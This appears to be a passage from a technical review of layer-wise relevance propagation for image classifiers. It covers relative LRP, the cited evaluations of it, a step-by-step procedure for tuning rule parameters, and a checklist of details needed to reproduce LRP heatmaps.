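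Relative LRP has no adjustable parameter, but it closely matches the epsilon rule when epsilon is much larger than every total in a layer. The epsilon rule then gives shares of about z_ij R_j / ε, while relative LRP gives z_ij R_j / M. In a dense layer, each denominator is the same for all neurons, so if the logit is positive, the two heatmaps differ only in scale. In convolutional layers, relative LRP also adjusts for the number of neurons each input feeds, which mainly matters near the edges of the image.

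Relative LRP therefore concentrates relevance on the inputs of strongly active neurons. In the tower-window detector example, the one strong neuron would pass down about thirteen times as much relevance as the 783 faint ones combined. This concentration is useful only if the faint responses are noise.

Like the epsilon rule with a fixed epsilon, relative LRP depends on the arbitrary scale of the weights. Rescaling one hidden neuron by ten without changing the network's output multiplies that neuron's shares by ten.

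Nyiri and Gibaru tested the method by keeping only the most relevant inputs, setting the rest to zero and measuring the network's accuracy:

- On photographs of cats and dogs, relative LRP reached an accuracy of 0.81 with 15% of the inputs. The next best method reached 0.62, where guessing would give about 0.5.
- On 2,000 synthetic images for the ImageNet categories, it beat the other LRP rules on VGG-16 and VGG-19.
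- On ResNet-50, they compared it only with the alpha-beta rule, because epsilon caused numerical overflow unless it was above 1, and gamma gave very poor heatmaps.

These results show that relative LRP finds inputs that are enough for the network to recognize many images. But every competitor used one rule throughout the network, so the results don't show that relative LRP can replace a well-chosen composite. One competitor was also badly configured, with alpha 0.5 and beta 0.5 in a formula that has a plus sign in front of beta, which credits opposing inputs with positive relevance. Several of the paper's examples compare relative LRP with this setting, including one where 87% of the most relevant pixels lay on the object under relative LRP and 35% under the competitor.

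The poor results for a large epsilon on ResNet-50 are surprising, since relative LRP behaves like LRP with an even larger epsilon. The difference may come from the skip connections, where relative LRP rescales the relevance of both branches before adding them. Comparing the two methods with identical handling of skip connections would show how much the rule itself contributes.

Gibaru and Nyiri's 2026 rule also sets alpha with a fixed formula, which still needs to be justified. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* instead uses perturbation tests to choose the rules for each network. This adapts the rules to the network, but the choice then depends on the test used.

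### A procedure for choosing settings

A small search is enough for most purposes, and the grid on VGG-13 suggests where to look:

1. Decide what the heatmap is for, and choose the main measure and a second, different one before looking at any results.
2. Canonize the network if necessary, and confirm that its outputs stay the same. Tune only after this step.
3. Choose a published composite as the fixed reference. For a plain convolutional classifier, EpsilonGammaBox with correct pixel bounds is a reasonable start.
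4. Split the images into one set for the search and one for the final test. Keep related images together, such as patches from the same patient, because near-copies in both sets would make the test too easy.
5. Vary gamma in the lowest layers and in the dense layers first. Three values for each give nine combinations. Discard any that give nearly the same heatmap for different classes.
6. Score the best combination and the reference once on the test images, using both measures. Keep the reference unless the tuned version is clearly better.
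7. Repeat the analysis with a few other settings that scored almost as well. If the conclusion about the network changes, the heatmaps don't support it.

The small grid also saves a lot of computation. With 100 images and 30 perturbation steps per image, testing nine combinations takes about 27,000 runs of the network, compared with almost 7.8 million for 2,592 combinations.

### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attributions. They argue that it isn't a fault for an explanation to depend on a reference input, as long as the researcher states which one and doesn't present the result as the only correct one. The same reasoning applies to LRP's rules and parameters. For another group to reproduce an LRP heatmap, a paper needs to give these details:

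| Detail | Reason |
|---|---|
| Network weights and pixel normalization | The bounds of the box rule depend on the normalization |
| Canonization, including the order of merges | Equivalent networks can give different heatmaps |
| Explained class and starting relevance | Starting from 1 instead of a negative logit reverses the signs |
| Rule for each layer, including pooling and additions | Layers without a rule may use the plain gradient |
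| Parameter values with the full formula | Beta has two sign conventions, and epsilon can be fixed or relative |
| Treatment of biases | Biases can absorb relevance or add to it |
| Software version and code | Defaults and rule definitions differ between packages |
| Channel combination, negative values, smoothing and scaling | These can change the picture after the backward pass |
| Settings tried, measures, and images used for search and test | Readers need them to judge a tuned score |
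| Scores of the fixed reference | They show what the search gained |

Jang and colleagues write that they used gamma in "the second and eighth layers", which must mean layers two to eight, since layers three to seven would otherwise have no rule. They also give epsilon as 0.25 without stating whether this is a fixed number or, as in Montavon's tutorial, a fraction of the layer's root mean square. The difference can matter because a fixed epsilon would filter far less in a layer with large totals.

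Pahde and colleagues number the layer groups differently in the text and in the caption to their example heatmaps. The caption goes up to convolutional layer 13, but a VGG-13 has only ten convolutional layers. The sign of beta is a common source of ambiguity, which Eitel and colleagues avoid by printing the condition α = 1 + β with the alpha-beta formula. They also link to their code, which is the safest place to check details that the text leaves open.
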